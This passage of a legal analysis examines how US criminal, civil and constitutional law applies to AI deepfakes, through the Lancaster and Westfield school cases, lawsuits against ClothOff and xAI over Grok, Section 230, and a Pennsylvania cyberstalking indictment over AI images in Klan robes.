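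Florida's offence of making sexual deepfakes might cover him, and so might the 2023 Texas law, which applies to anyone who "produces or distributes" a sexual deepfake video without consent. If the colleagues were children, he would be in far more trouble, because merely possessing sexual abuse images of real children is a crime throughout the United States.

There is a reasonable case against punishing someone who makes sexual deepfakes of colleagues but never shares them. People have always been free to imagine their colleagues naked, or to draw them, and nobody is worse off if the picture stays private. Enforcing a ban on private fakes would also mean searching people's devices for images they never shared. The Copyright Office similarly recommended liability for digital replicas in general only when they are distributed. Free speech protections may also limit a ban on private images.

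One argument for criminalizing the creation of a sexual deepfake, even if its maker never shares it, is that the file may spread anyway. A realistic video is easier to copy than a drawing, and it can leave a laptop through a hack, a repair shop or an angry former partner. By then a penalty for distribution comes too late for the woman depicted, and whoever spread the file may be impossible to find. She may also be harmed without any leak. If she discovers that a colleague has made sexual fakes of her, she has to decide whether she can keep working with him.

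A ban on making sexual fakes of real, identifiable people without their consent therefore seems justified, at least when the fake is deliberate and realistic. Prison is harder to justify for a single image that nobody else has seen. The colleague would probably want the files deleted before anything else, but the federal Act doesn't give her that. Its removal process applies to platforms, and its forfeiture rules apply only after a conviction for publishing.

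## School cases and ClothOff: young offenders, tool makers and platforms

When a child makes a sexual deepfake, a court is unlikely to detain him, and he has no money to pay damages. Victims' families therefore try to hold someone else responsible, usually the school or the company whose software made the picture. Two incidents in 2023, at schools in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and Westfield, New Jersey, show how far these efforts have succeeded.

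### The Lancaster Country Day School case

Two boys at this private school, both 14 at the time, collected pictures of girls they knew, mostly from social media, and used an AI app to make the girls appear nude. The Lancaster County District Attorney's Office counted 347 images and videos and 60 victims. Of the victims, 48 were students at the school and 59 were under 18. The boys swapped the fakes in a private chat on Discord, a messaging platform. The app made users wait between batches, so the boys opened several email accounts to avoid the wait.

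The fakes came to light in November 2023, when one boy sent a picture to the wrong chat room, apparently by mistake. Someone reported him by name to Safe2Say Something, the state's anonymous tip line for schools. The school received the tip but did not call the police. The criminal investigation began only after parents went to the police in May 2024.

In December 2024 the district attorney announced about 240 charges against each boy. Most were for four offences, including sexual abuse of children and possession of child pornography, with one count of each for every girl under 18. Pennsylvania had just amended its criminal law to expressly cover AI-made child sexual abuse material, but the amendments took effect on 20 December 2024 and could not apply to pictures made earlier.

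Prosecutors therefore relied on the older law and treated the pictures as "morphed" images, which combine a real child's picture with an adult or virtual body. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on wholly virtual child pornography but left open whether the government may punish morphed images of real children. Several federal appeals courts have since held that it may. One boy's lawyer said the charges raised "very interesting, underlying legal issues" that another case would have to settle, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Teens get probation after using AI to create fake nudes of classmates* (2026). She did not name the issues, but one was probably whether the government may punish morphed images.

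The court never ruled on the question because both boys admitted the main charges on 12 March 2026. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teenagers Admit in Juvenile Court to Numerous Felonies* (2026) lists 59 felony counts of manufacturing child sexual abuse material, a conspiracy count and a misdemeanour.

### What juvenile court can give a victim

Two weeks later Judge Leonard Brown gave each boy six months of probation and 60 hours of community service, and ordered them to stay away from the victims. They must also pay $12,000 towards the victims' counselling, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that each boy pays that amount. Split equally among all 59 girls, the money would come to about $400 each, enough for a few therapy sessions.

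Juvenile court exists mainly to rehabilitate the child who broke the law. The judge finds the child "delinquent" instead of convicting him. Under Pennsylvania law, judges must also consider a child's earning capacity when they set restitution. Brown said adults who had done the same would probably be going to state prison. If the boys stay out of trouble, they can have the case erased from their records after two years.

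Juvenile cases in Pennsylvania are normally closed, but the girls got a public hearing because the admitted charges would be felonies for an adult. More than 100 students and parents came. Neither boy apologised, and one young woman described how one of them had listened sympathetically while she confided in him about the pictures, before anyone knew he had helped make them.

Several victims feared that the pictures would turn up again years later, and juvenile court can do little about that. A judge can order a boy to hand over his own copies, but has no power in his case over strangers who may have saved others. The judge also cannot order the school to change its policies or the app to shut down, because neither is a party to the case. Harsher sentences for the boys would not have solved any of these problems.

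Pennsylvania's 2024 amendments would make a similar prosecution simpler today, since they explicitly cover AI-made material. They would probably not change the sentence, because a 14-year-old would still normally go to juvenile court. The Take It Down Act might not apply, because it is unclear whether swapping pictures in a private chat counts as publishing them.

### Whether the school is liable

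The district attorney decided that the school's staff had committed no crime by failing to report the tip. They had a legal duty to report child abuse, but the state's definition excluded most harm that one child does to another, and the exceptions did not include the AI offences. She urged lawmakers to add them. The head of the school and the president of its board had already resigned in November 2024, a day after parents sued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024).

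A civil court can still find that the school was careless. Families sued in federal court in June 2026 (Law360, *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*) and have since amended their complaint. The 23 November version lists 13 students and 18 parents as plaintiffs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the school interviewed the accused boy, accepted his denial, and neither checked any devices nor warned the girls' parents. The boys allegedly kept making fakes for at least six more months, and a senior administrator allegedly told parents that "boys will be boys".

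The school asked the court to dismiss an earlier version of the complaint in July. According to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026), it argued that the tip line belongs to the state attorney general's office, which counts as law enforcement and could have investigated. The school also says it sent that office its own findings in December 2023. If this is right, it reasonably answers the claim that nobody told the authorities, but it doesn't explain why the parents heard nothing. No ruling has come to light.

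The families' federal claim against the school relies on Title IX, which bans sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money. Under *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), a school is liable for harassment between students only if it knew about severe harassment and responded with "deliberate indifference", which requires more than carelessness. An interview that ended with a denial may have been a poor investigation, but the school will argue that it was still a response.

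Because the school is private, it can also dispute that it received federal money. The families point to an internet subsidy and a pandemic loan, and the school may reply that the loan had ended before the tip arrived. Even if the families win under Title IX, they might receive little compensation, because most of what the girls suffered was emotional distress. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Supreme Court refused damages for emotional distress under two similar laws, and many lower courts have applied the ruling to Title IX. The negligence claims may therefore be worth more, although Pennsylvania restricts claims for distress caused by carelessness.

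The families have also sued the boys and their parents. Pennsylvania makes parents automatically liable for a child's wilful wrongdoing, but only up to $1,000 for each injured person and $2,500 in total. To get more from the parents, the families would have to show that the parents themselves were careless.

Other schools have faced similar complaints. In the Council Rock district, also in Pennsylvania, parents said administrators waited five days before contacting the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Schools answer that they don't run criminal investigations and have limited power over what students do at home. The Supreme Court did restrict schools' control of off-campus speech in *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), but it expressly left them room to act against serious bullying or harassment of particular people, which describes these cases well.

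### Westfield and the 2022 federal claim

In 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey made and shared AI nudes of female classmates. One of the girls, Francesca Mani, was 14 and unknown to the public. She has since become a prominent campaigner, so she is no longer a clear example of a private individual. New Jersey 101.5 reports that none of the boys faced charges. A later state law, which does not cover the Westfield case, makes it a crime to make or distribute such images without consent, with a fine of up to $30,000 and possible prison time.

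Another girl, who is anonymous, alleges that a classmate turned an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a nude image in 2023. New Jersey 101.5 reports only that she comes from Union County, which includes Westfield. She has sued the boy and, in a separate case, the maker of the app, according to India Weekly. There is no known ruling in the case against the boy.

The most direct federal claim against someone in the boy's position comes from a 2022 law that lets people sue over intimate images disclosed without their consent. A plaintiff must show that the defendant knew she had not consented or recklessly ignored that possibility. She can claim either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees, and a judge can let her use a pseudonym. The fixed sum matters to a teenager because she has no salary or business from which to calculate losses.

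Lawyers disagree about whether this right covers fakes. The statute applies to a picture that shows the intimate parts "of an identifiable individual". A defendant can argue that the body in a fake belongs to a stranger or to nobody, so the picture doesn't show the plaintiff's body. The plaintiff can reply that everyone who sees the picture identifies her, and that a law about humiliation should cover what the picture seems to show.

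The Take It Down Act gives her another argument. It uses the 2022 definition of an "intimate visual depiction" and defines a digital forgery as one, which makes sense only if the 2022 definition covers fakes. This seems the better reading, but no appeals court appears to have adopted it, and a defendant can point out that Congress is still debating a bill to add fakes expressly.

### The DEFIANCE Act

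The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), the bill would let a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it in order to share it. The fixed damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Labelling the image as fake would be no defence. Victims would have ten years to sue, starting once they were adults and knew about the image.

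The DEFIANCE Act would help in two situations that existing federal law handles badly. The 2022 right depends on disclosure, while the bill would also cover someone who makes a fake of a colleague and keeps it. Its long deadline would let girls who were 14 when a classmate made the pictures wait to sue until they were adults with their own lawyers. By then the classmate might also have a job and be able to pay something.

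The DEFIANCE Act is not law. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported in November that the bill had stalled in the House of Representatives, which has not voted on it. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page, warns that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't act before Congress adjourns.

### Suing ClothOff

ClothOff is a website and app that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. According to New Jersey 101.5, it advertised that users could "undress anyone" and had more than 3 million users in November 2024. Major app stores and social networks have banned it, but it still worked on the web and through Telegram when TechCrunch published *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake*.

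The Union County teenager and her parents sued in federal court in New Jersey in October 2025, with help from a clinic at Yale Law School. They mainly allege that ClothOff lacks the safeguards needed to stop people making sexual images of children or of adults who haven't agreed (*Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn*, Mealey's, 2025). They want the court to order the images deleted and the site shut down. ClothOff says its system can't process pictures of minors and deletes all data automatically. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the allegations that the service was used on schoolgirls in New Jersey and Spain.

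Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, notes that earlier lawsuits had mostly targeted the people who made and shared the fakes. The people behind ClothOff are harder to find than a classmate because the company that owns the site is registered in the British Virgin Islands and the two alleged developers apparently live in Minsk, Belarus.

Before an American court can decide a case, the plaintiff has to serve the defendants, which means formally delivering the court papers. Plaintiffs usually serve defendants abroad through the Hague Service Convention, a treaty under which a government office in the other country delivers the documents. This is slow and requires a correct address. A federal judge can approve another method, such as email, if no treaty forbids it. According to Kalish and Madara's *Federal Court Approves Email and Website Service on Foreign Defendant*, New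 Jersey's federal court also considers whether the method is likely to reach the defendant and whether the plaintiff first made a genuine attempt at ordinary service. In the patent case it describes, the judge refused at first because the plaintiff had not shown enough facts.

The rules on serving defendants by email are unsettled. In *Amazon.com Inc v. Parkhomenko* (2024), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington observed that Belarus had joined the Convention and had not expressly objected to email. A federal appeals court in New York has since taken a stricter view, but the law firm Reed Smith explains that email remains possible when a diligent search fails to find the defendant's address, because the Convention then doesn't apply. This creates an odd incentive, since a plaintiff who has a good address in Minsk may have to use the slower official route,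 while one whose search failed may be allowed to use email.

If the defendants never respond, the court can rule against them by default. It would still need jurisdiction over the foreign defendants, which the many Americans who used ClothOff should help establish. A court in Belarus is unlikely to enforce the judgment. An injunction could still be useful in the United States, because it also binds people who learn of it and keep actively helping the defendants violate it. The family's lawyers could take it to American companies that supply the site's web address, hosting or payments. The site might return under another name, but it would lose customers each time.

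The lawsuit was still pending in April 2026. No later ruling has been found, nor any sign that the defendants have appeared in court. The voice-cloning company Lovo, by contrast, had an office and lawyers.

### Section 230 and who makes the picture

Companies that do appear in court may have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a student posts a fake on a social network, the victim can sue the student but generally not the network, even if the network was slow to react. The Take It Down Act avoids this obstacle by having a federal agency enforce its removal duty.

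Section 230 protects a company only for other people's information, not for material that the company is "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing. Discord did not create the Lancaster pictures, so it could probably rely on Section 230 if the families sued it for carrying them. The AI app is in a different position because its software created the image.

A company can reply that its model is only a tool. The user chose the girl, uploaded her photograph and asked for the nude, so the company is no more the author than a maker of photo-editing software would be. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that websites are protected if they offer neutral tools, but not if they materially contribute to what makes the content unlawful.

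On that test, the argument against protection looks strong. The boys in Lancaster supplied lawful pictures of clothed girls, and the app added everything that made the pictures unlawful. An app built to undress people is hardly neutral. The argument is somewhat weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because most of the pictures it generates are harmless and an unlawful one depends more on the user's request, though the chatbot still generates the naked body.

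The Lancaster and ClothOff cases are in states covered by the Third Circuit, whose law may further help the plaintiffs. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations of other people's videos, because choosing what to show someone was TikTok's own speech. If recommending an existing video counts as the company's own speech, generating a new picture ought to as well. Some lawyers think *Anderson* went too far, and other appeals courts don't have to follow it.

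If a company lost the protection, the victim could argue her case but would still have to prove the company liable. The Lancaster families accuse the unnamed AI companies of negligence and also rely on a federal statute that lets people sue for at least $150,000 over certain sexual crimes committed against them as children. The statutory claim requires a violation of one of the criminal laws the statute lists, most of which require knowledge. A company could argue that its software ran automatically and nobody there knew about any particular girl. The families would probably answer that a company can't let anonymous users pay to undress people in pictures and then claim surprise when some of the pictures show children. The families also have to find out which companies to sue, since their complaint doesn't identify the app.

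### The lawsuits over Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now called SpaceXAI), is the most likely source of a clear ruling on Section 230, because its maker has American offices and plenty of money. Women who say Grok made sexual fakes of them are suing the company in a proposed class action in federal court in California. Three high school students in Tennessee sued in March 2026 over pictures Grok allegedly made from their real photographs. In July new plaintiffs joined what appears to be the same case, which also names the image-generation company Stability AI as a defendant (Huo, 2026, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*). Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, which alleges that the company trains Grok on abusive pictures it generated.

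The rulings reported so far are procedural, but two of them matter to private people. A judge let the women remain anonymous because their fear of threats and retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Without anonymity, a person suing over a fake would have to attach their name to it in a public record. In late September 2026, a judge refused to pause the women's case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

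Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that the company used its terms of service to argue that its dispute with Ashley St. Clair belongs in Texas. St. Clair has a child with Musk and is not clearly a private individual. The argument should be weaker against a girl who never signed up for Grok, because she hasn't agreed to its terms.

No court in the Grok cases appears to have ruled on Section 230 yet. xAI has sued a user over sexual images of children made with Grok, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). The lawsuit fits the argument that the person who types the request is responsible. A jury could decide that both are responsible, the user for requesting the image and xAI for making it.

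### Public enforcement against the sites

A city or state can sue these companies without asking any victim to give evidence or pay a lawyer. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that make sexual fakes from ordinary photographs. The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public lawyers sue businesses that break other laws, including those on intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The lawyers can seek penalties and court orders without proving what any particular victim lost.

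By June 2025 one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business, and ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. No private lawsuit against such a site seems to have achieved as much. But the other operators include foreign companies, so the city has some of the same trouble finding them as the teenager in New Jersey. The penalties also go to the government, so a woman whose picture one of the sites altered benefits if the site closes but receives no compensation.

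Authorities can also reach foreign sites by seizing domain names, as federal prosecutors did in June 2026. The Department of Justice (2026) credited France with helping.

Minnesota has gone further. Since 1 August 2026 it has banned apps and websites that let users generate sexualised images of people without their consent, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI, supported by the Justice Department, asked a federal judge to block the law during its legal challenge. Judge Donovan Frank refused in September, citing "the undisputed harm stemming from AI-nudification technology", as Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*. The refusal does not settle whether the law is valid. If the law survives, a state will be able to penalise a tool maker for offering the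 service, without first having to find the user.

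## A Pennsylvania cyberstalking indictment: general impersonation laws and free speech

Laws against sexual fakes don't cover a fake picture of someone in a Ku Klux Klan robe. In *United States v. Testa* (2026), federal prosecutors in Philadelphia charged a man under the cyberstalking statute, accusing him of posting such pictures. No jury has heard the allegations. The pictures showed a local official and a former police officer, and the man had publicly criticised their township for more than a year. That gives him a free speech defence that people who make sexual fakes rarely have.

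### The dispute in Whitpain Township

Scott Testa, 60, owned rental properties in Whitpain Township, near Philadelphia. Police1's *Man accused of posting AI image of Pa. officer, town official*, which relies on NBC Philadelphia's reading of the indictment, traces the quarrel to 2018, when police began answering calls about rental disputes at his properties. Notices of code violations followed. In 2024 Testa reported a break-in and stolen jewellery. Police called the report unfounded, although two people were charged with harassment and disorderly conduct over the incident.

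Testa then wrote to officials attacking the investigation. After the township took him to court over the code violations, he set up a website criticising it. He claimed that the township was targeting him because he was in an interracial relationship and that racists ran it, which explains why the later pictures used Klan robes.

The charges concern Testa's conduct in April 2026. Prosecutors allege that on 28 April he posted on Reddit an AI-altered image of the former officer in a white robe, with the name of the officer's current employer in the background. The post falsely claimed that the officer had been fired and faced a federal civil rights lawsuit. Testa allegedly sent similar claims to more than 50 people at the officer's new workplace. He also allegedly posted pictures of the officer's colleagues with their contact details and racist quotations he had made up. Other posts named the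 officer's children, gave a home address and falsely accused the officer of beating up a disabled child.

A second image showed the township official and his family, including young children, in Klan robes with their faces visible. MyChesCo's *Man Charged in Disturbing Cyberstalking Campaign* reports that Testa directed messages at the official, including "we are watching you" and "we are coming". Testa appeared in court on 8 September 2026, and a judge ordered him held until trial. There is no known plea or verdict. He faces up to ten years in prison on two counts.

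Neither man is clearly a private individual. The official works for local government. In defamation cases, courts usually treat police officers as public officials when the statement is about their police work, sometimes after they have left the job. The children are private by any test, and most of the officer's colleagues probably are too.

### Cyberstalking, element by element

The federal offence, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, requires an act, an intent and a result. The act is a course of conduct carried out by mail, the internet or another channel of interstate communication. Testa's alleged posts and emails should easily meet that requirement.

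The result can be the target's reasonable fear of death or serious injury, either to the target or to a close relative or partner. It can also be substantial emotional distress to any of those people, and it is enough that the conduct was an attempt to cause that distress or would reasonably be expected to cause it. Prosecutors are using the distress version against Testa. They don't have to show that anyone believed the pictures, because an official can be badly distressed by an image of his children in Klan robes even if everyone knows it is fake.

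The maximum sentence for each count is usually five years, but it rises to ten if the victim is under 18. Prosecutors announced a maximum total of ten years for the two counts, which suggests they are treating the two men, not the children, as the victims.

Intent is the difficult element. The defendant must mean to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to put them under surveillance for one of those purposes. "Harass" could cover much ordinary rudeness, but the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania has read it narrowly.

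That court did so in a case about impersonation without AI. Georgetown Law rejected Ho Ka Terence Yung after a bad interview with one of its graduates. According to Justia's *United States v. Yung* (2022), he then published fake obituaries for the interviewer's wife and son, along with profiles and blogs in the interviewer's name that contained Klan material. He also posed as the wife in an advertisement seeking a "sex slave", and strange men came to the house.

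Yung pleaded guilty but argued that the statute punished too much protected speech. Judge Stephanos Bibas agreed that a broad reading would be unconstitutional, because it could criminalize filling a councilman's voicemail with complaints about a vote. He therefore held that to "intimidate" means to put the victim in fear of death or bodily injury, and that to "harass" means to distress the victim "by threatening, intimidating, or the like". On that reading, the court upheld the statute and affirmed Yung's conviction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Limits Ban on Speech That Causes "Substantial Emotional Distress"* quotes the opinion at length.

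Causing distress on purpose is therefore not enough in Pennsylvania. Prosecutors need a threat, or speech that forms part of some other crime.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, took a similar view in *United States v. Dennis* (2025), a case with three victims. A lawyer whose firm had removed him as a partner sent about 4,800 text messages to one former colleague and more than 5,000 to another. Hardly any mentioned violence outright. He told one colleague to sleep with one eye open and wrote that he would "chase down" the other's children. The court decided that a jury could read these messages as threats of physical harm, given how many there were and what else he had written.

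A third former partner received 23 texts in one night, including "I will find you". The court reversed the conviction for those texts. The Second Circuit Criminal Law Blog's *Second Circuit Uses Context to Draw Line on “True Threats” Evidence* explains that they showed, at most, frustration and a wish to embarrass the man professionally.

The trial judge in that case had told the jury that to harass someone means "to cause worry or distress". The other two convictions stood partly because Dennis had not objected to the instruction on free speech grounds. Testa's lawyers will presumably object to any similar instruction.

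### What the Klan pictures add to the case

The threats to the township official could probably support a conviction without any picture. "We are coming" is menacing from someone who has also written "we are watching you". The defence can answer that the rest of the message was about the official's career, and that promising to run someone "out of town" is a common figure of speech in local politics.

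The picture makes that answer less convincing because it showed the writer knew what the official's children looked like, but a real photograph would have shown the same. Stewart (2025), in *United States v. Jubert*, upheld the conviction of a Mississippi man who posted an unaltered photograph of a former boss's daughters with the words "Might just need to talk to these 2 LOL". He had also written that their father's life would "cease". He received 27 months in prison.

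The defence can use that case too. Jubert compared his posts to political exaggeration, which the Constitution protects. Judge Stewart rejected the comparison partly because the posts had nothing to do with public officials and "targeted a private individual and his family". Testa can argue that his posts were about officials and how they had treated him.

The count concerning the former officer looks weaker, at least from press reports, because the threatening messages were directed at the official. To support the officer's count, prosecutors have the robe, the false claims, the children's names, the address and the emails to his workplace. Posting his home address beside an accusation of beating a disabled child could be meant to invite someone to visit, and a jury might see it as a threat. The emails look more like an attempt to embarrass him professionally, which was not enough in Dennis's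 case, but they may still count as part of a larger pattern. The Maryland U.S. Attorney's Office describes a cyberstalking case against a Navy commander, Leidel, who repeatedly emailed false claims to a man's supervisors to get him fired. However, Leidel had harassed that man and a second victim for several years.

The pictures alone would probably not support a conviction for cyberstalking in Pennsylvania. Drawing someone in a Klan robe is an old way of calling him a racist, which courts usually treat as opinion. But viewers who take a realistic image for a photograph would believe he wore the robe. The officer could sue for defamation over such an image, and has until late April 2027 to do so under Pennsylvania's one-year limit, but the cyberstalking statute does not make defamation a crime.

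The use of AI helps prosecutors more as evidence of what Testa knew and wanted. A person who generated a picture cannot claim he thought it was real, as someone who only forwarded it could. Making a picture of a man's children in Klan robes also takes some deliberate effort, and including the children seems to have little purpose except to upset their father.

If Testa is convicted, the victims might recover some of what they spent protecting themselves. The trial court ordered Yung to repay about $70,000 that the interviewer had spent on investigators. It also ordered $130,000 for Georgetown's security measures, but the appeals court set that part aside because the university had suffered no damage to its property. The officer's employer would probably be denied repayment for the same reason.

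### A Georgia student and the same charge

In June 2026 a man appeared in federal court in Georgia on cyberstalking charges involving a college student. WSB-TV's *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student* (2026) describes an alleged months-long campaign of fake social media accounts, racist messages and AI-generated nude images. These charges are also unproven, and no outcome is known.

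The student is much more clearly a private individual than either man in Whitpain. Fake nude images of her are not plausibly comment on local government, so the defendant would find it hard to present the campaign as political speech. The images could also have supported a charge under the Take It Down Act if he published them after May 2025. Cyberstalking has the advantage, as in Strahler's case, that one count can cover the accounts, the messages and the pictures together.

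Cyberstalking law would protect the student less if the accounts and messages had come from several people who each posted once, because the crime requires a pattern of conduct by the person charged. It also requires an aim that courts accept as harassment or intimidation, so a single convincing fake with no threat usually falls outside it, however much damage it does. To charge someone over such a fake, a prosecutor needs a law that makes impersonation itself a crime.

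### Older laws against posing as someone online

Several states passed laws against online impersonation between 2008 and 2011, mainly because people were opening social media accounts in other people's names. These laws don't mention AI, but they cover a cloned voice or a generated photograph just as they cover a stolen one, if the other elements of the offence are met. The newer laws, all from 2025, target the fabricated material itself.

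| Law | What the person must do | Required intent | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Penal Code 528.5 | Credibly impersonate a real person online without consent | To harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud | 1 year |
| New York Penal Law 190.25 | Impersonate someone by internet or other electronic means | To gain a benefit, or to injure or defraud | 364 days |
| Texas Penal Code 33.07 | Use someone's name or persona without consent to create a web page or post messages | To harm, defraud, intimidate or threaten | 10 years |
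| Pennsylvania Act 35 | Make a forged digital likeness and distribute it as genuine | To defraud or injure, or to help someone else do so | 5 years, or 7 if part of a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal |
| Washington House Bill 1205 | Use a forged digital likeness | To defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate, or any other unlawful purpose | 364 days |
| New Jersey's 2025 deepfake law | Make or share deceptive audio or visual media | An unlawful purpose, or a plan to commit another offence | 5 years |

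The older laws are difficult to apply because they require the defendant to "impersonate" someone. In California, an impersonation is credible only if someone would reasonably believe, or did believe, that the defendant was the person copied. A caller who uses a clone of a grandson's voice meets that test, but someone who circulates a fake recording of a principal does not. The sender of the Pikesville email pretended to have caught the principal, Eiswert, saying something, and nobody who received the email thought that Eiswert had sent it.

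Testa's posts also depicted the officer and the official but, as far as the reports show, were not presented as coming from either of them. These laws better suit conduct like Yung's use of fake profiles to pose as someone else.

The Texas law may reach a little further because it refers to using a person's "persona" and doesn't define the term. A prosecutor could argue that a video of a woman appearing to speak uses her persona, no matter who posts it. The defence would reply that the offence is called "online impersonation" and that a persona is something a person adopts. Texas also has a separate, lesser offence for misleading emails and texts sent in someone else's name.

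In *People v. Golb* (2014), New York's highest court held that intending to damage someone's reputation can count as intending to injure them under the state's impersonation law, but that trivial injuries don't count. The defendant had sent emails in the names of scholars who disagreed with his father about the Dead Sea Scrolls, including one in which a professor seemed to admit to plagiarism. The court also held that opening an email account in another person's name is not a crime if nobody uses it.

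New York's misdemeanour is better than Maryland's new felony in one respect, because it covers harm to reputation, which the felony's list of harms leaves out. California goes further by letting people sue if an impersonation causes them damage or loss. But prosecutors seem to have used these laws mostly for fake profiles and emails, and cases involving AI appear to be rare.

### Pennsylvania's Act 35 and its neighbours

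Pennsylvania's *Act 35* (2025) made digital forgery a crime from 5 September 2025. A forged digital likeness under the act can be a picture, video or audio recording of a real person. Unlike a digital forgery in federal law, it doesn't have to be sexual.

The likeness must closely resemble a genuine image or recording of the person and be likely to deceive a reasonable person. It must also misrepresent the person's appearance, speech or behaviour so much that its "fundamental character" changes, and the person must not have consented. The offence therefore covers a fake recording of a principal giving a racist speech, but not a filter that smooths someone's skin.

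The defendant must also have made the fake and distributed it as genuine, intending to defraud or injure someone or to help another person do so. He need not have known that it was a forgery if he reasonably should have. Crowell & Moring's *Forged Faces, Real Liability* (2025), a law firm's summary, refers to "creating or disseminating" deepfakes, but the Act joins the two with "and". On the natural reading, someone who only shares a stranger's fake commits no offence under the Act, even if he knows that it is fake and wants to harm the person in it.

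The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law* describes fakes intended to injure people as felonies. Under the Act, they are first-degree misdemeanours unless they are part of a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a first-degree misdemeanour in Pennsylvania can still bring five years in prison. Someone who faked a recording to get a colleague sacked could face that sentence if "injure" covers lost reputation or lost work. The Act doesn't define the word, but the offence is grouped with forgery and fraud, where it would be odd to require physical injury.

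Testa's alleged posts came seven months after the Act took effect, so state prosecutors could in theory charge him under it. They would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable person would believe the picture of the officer was a real photograph, and that Testa presented it as one. The false claims in the same post would help their case, since they read as an exposé. The family picture would be harder to prosecute, because a reader might well doubt that a township official would dress his children in Klan robes and let a photograph of them become public. No charge under Act 35 has come to light, against Testa or anyone else.

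Act 35 exempts companies that provide or develop the technology used to make a fake, as well as internet services, regardless of what they knew. It also creates no private right of action, so a victim who wants damages must rely on defamation and the other older torts.

Washington's law expressly covers harassment, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to argue about what "injure" means. But according to Crowell & Moring, it exempts "matters of cultural, historical, political, religious, educational, newsworthy, or public interest". A defence lawyer could try to fit many harmful fakes into that list. For example, a principal's racist outburst would certainly be newsworthy if it were real. The better view must be that an invented outburst isn't news, although the exemption as summarised doesn't say so. The law also protects online platforms, but only if they respond promptly to requests to remove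 a fake.

New Jersey passed its law after the Westfield case, and it isn't limited to sexual images. Whether it applies depends largely on whether the defendant planned to commit another offence, such as harassment. Harassment is ordinarily one of the least serious offences in New Jersey, but using a deepfake to commit it can mean three to five years in prison. The victim can also sue, which makes the law more useful than Pennsylvania's when the local prosecutor isn't interested.

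### Why a lie alone is not a crime

All six laws require a bad purpose, mainly because of the First Amendment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a man who had never served in the military said at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. Congress had made that lie a crime, and the Supreme Court struck the law down. Four justices rejected the idea that false statements are unprotected simply because they are false. Two more agreed with the result and pointed out that valid laws against lying usually require proof of specific harm to identifiable people.

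The justices did not cast doubt on laws against fraud, perjury or defamation, where the lie harms someone or threatens to. General impersonation laws are meant to cover only lies of this kind, mainly by requiring intent to defraud or injure.

Courts have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images on different grounds. The highest courts of Vermont, in *State v. VanBuren* (2018), and Illinois, in *People v. Austin* (2019), reasoned that people have a strong interest in keeping their naked bodies private and that the public has almost no interest in seeing them. Vermont's law requires an intent to harm, harass or coerce, but the Illinois court upheld a law without that requirement. So such a law doesn't always have to require intent to harm, at least where the subject is so private.

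That reasoning applies fairly well to sexual fakes, although a fake reveals nothing true about the person. It hardly applies to a fake of someone giving a speech or wearing a robe, because those subjects aren't private. When the person is an official, they may be the subjects that free speech law protects most.

Goldman, in *Anti-Cyberstalking Statute Must Be Read Narrowly to Keep It Constitutional*, asks whether the ruling on Yung will affect intimate-image laws that use the words "harass" and "intimidate". It could affect Virginia's 2019 law, which uses both. If "harass" there required something like a threat, a man who posted a fake nude of a colleague to humiliate her might not be covered. But Virginia's courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of a different statute, and they have less reason to do so when the picture is sexual.

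### California's election laws and the parody problem

In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, published a mock campaign advertisement that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to ridicule her candidacy. He labelled it a parody. California soon passed two laws on deceptive election media, and he sued. One law restricted distributing such media near an election, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it.

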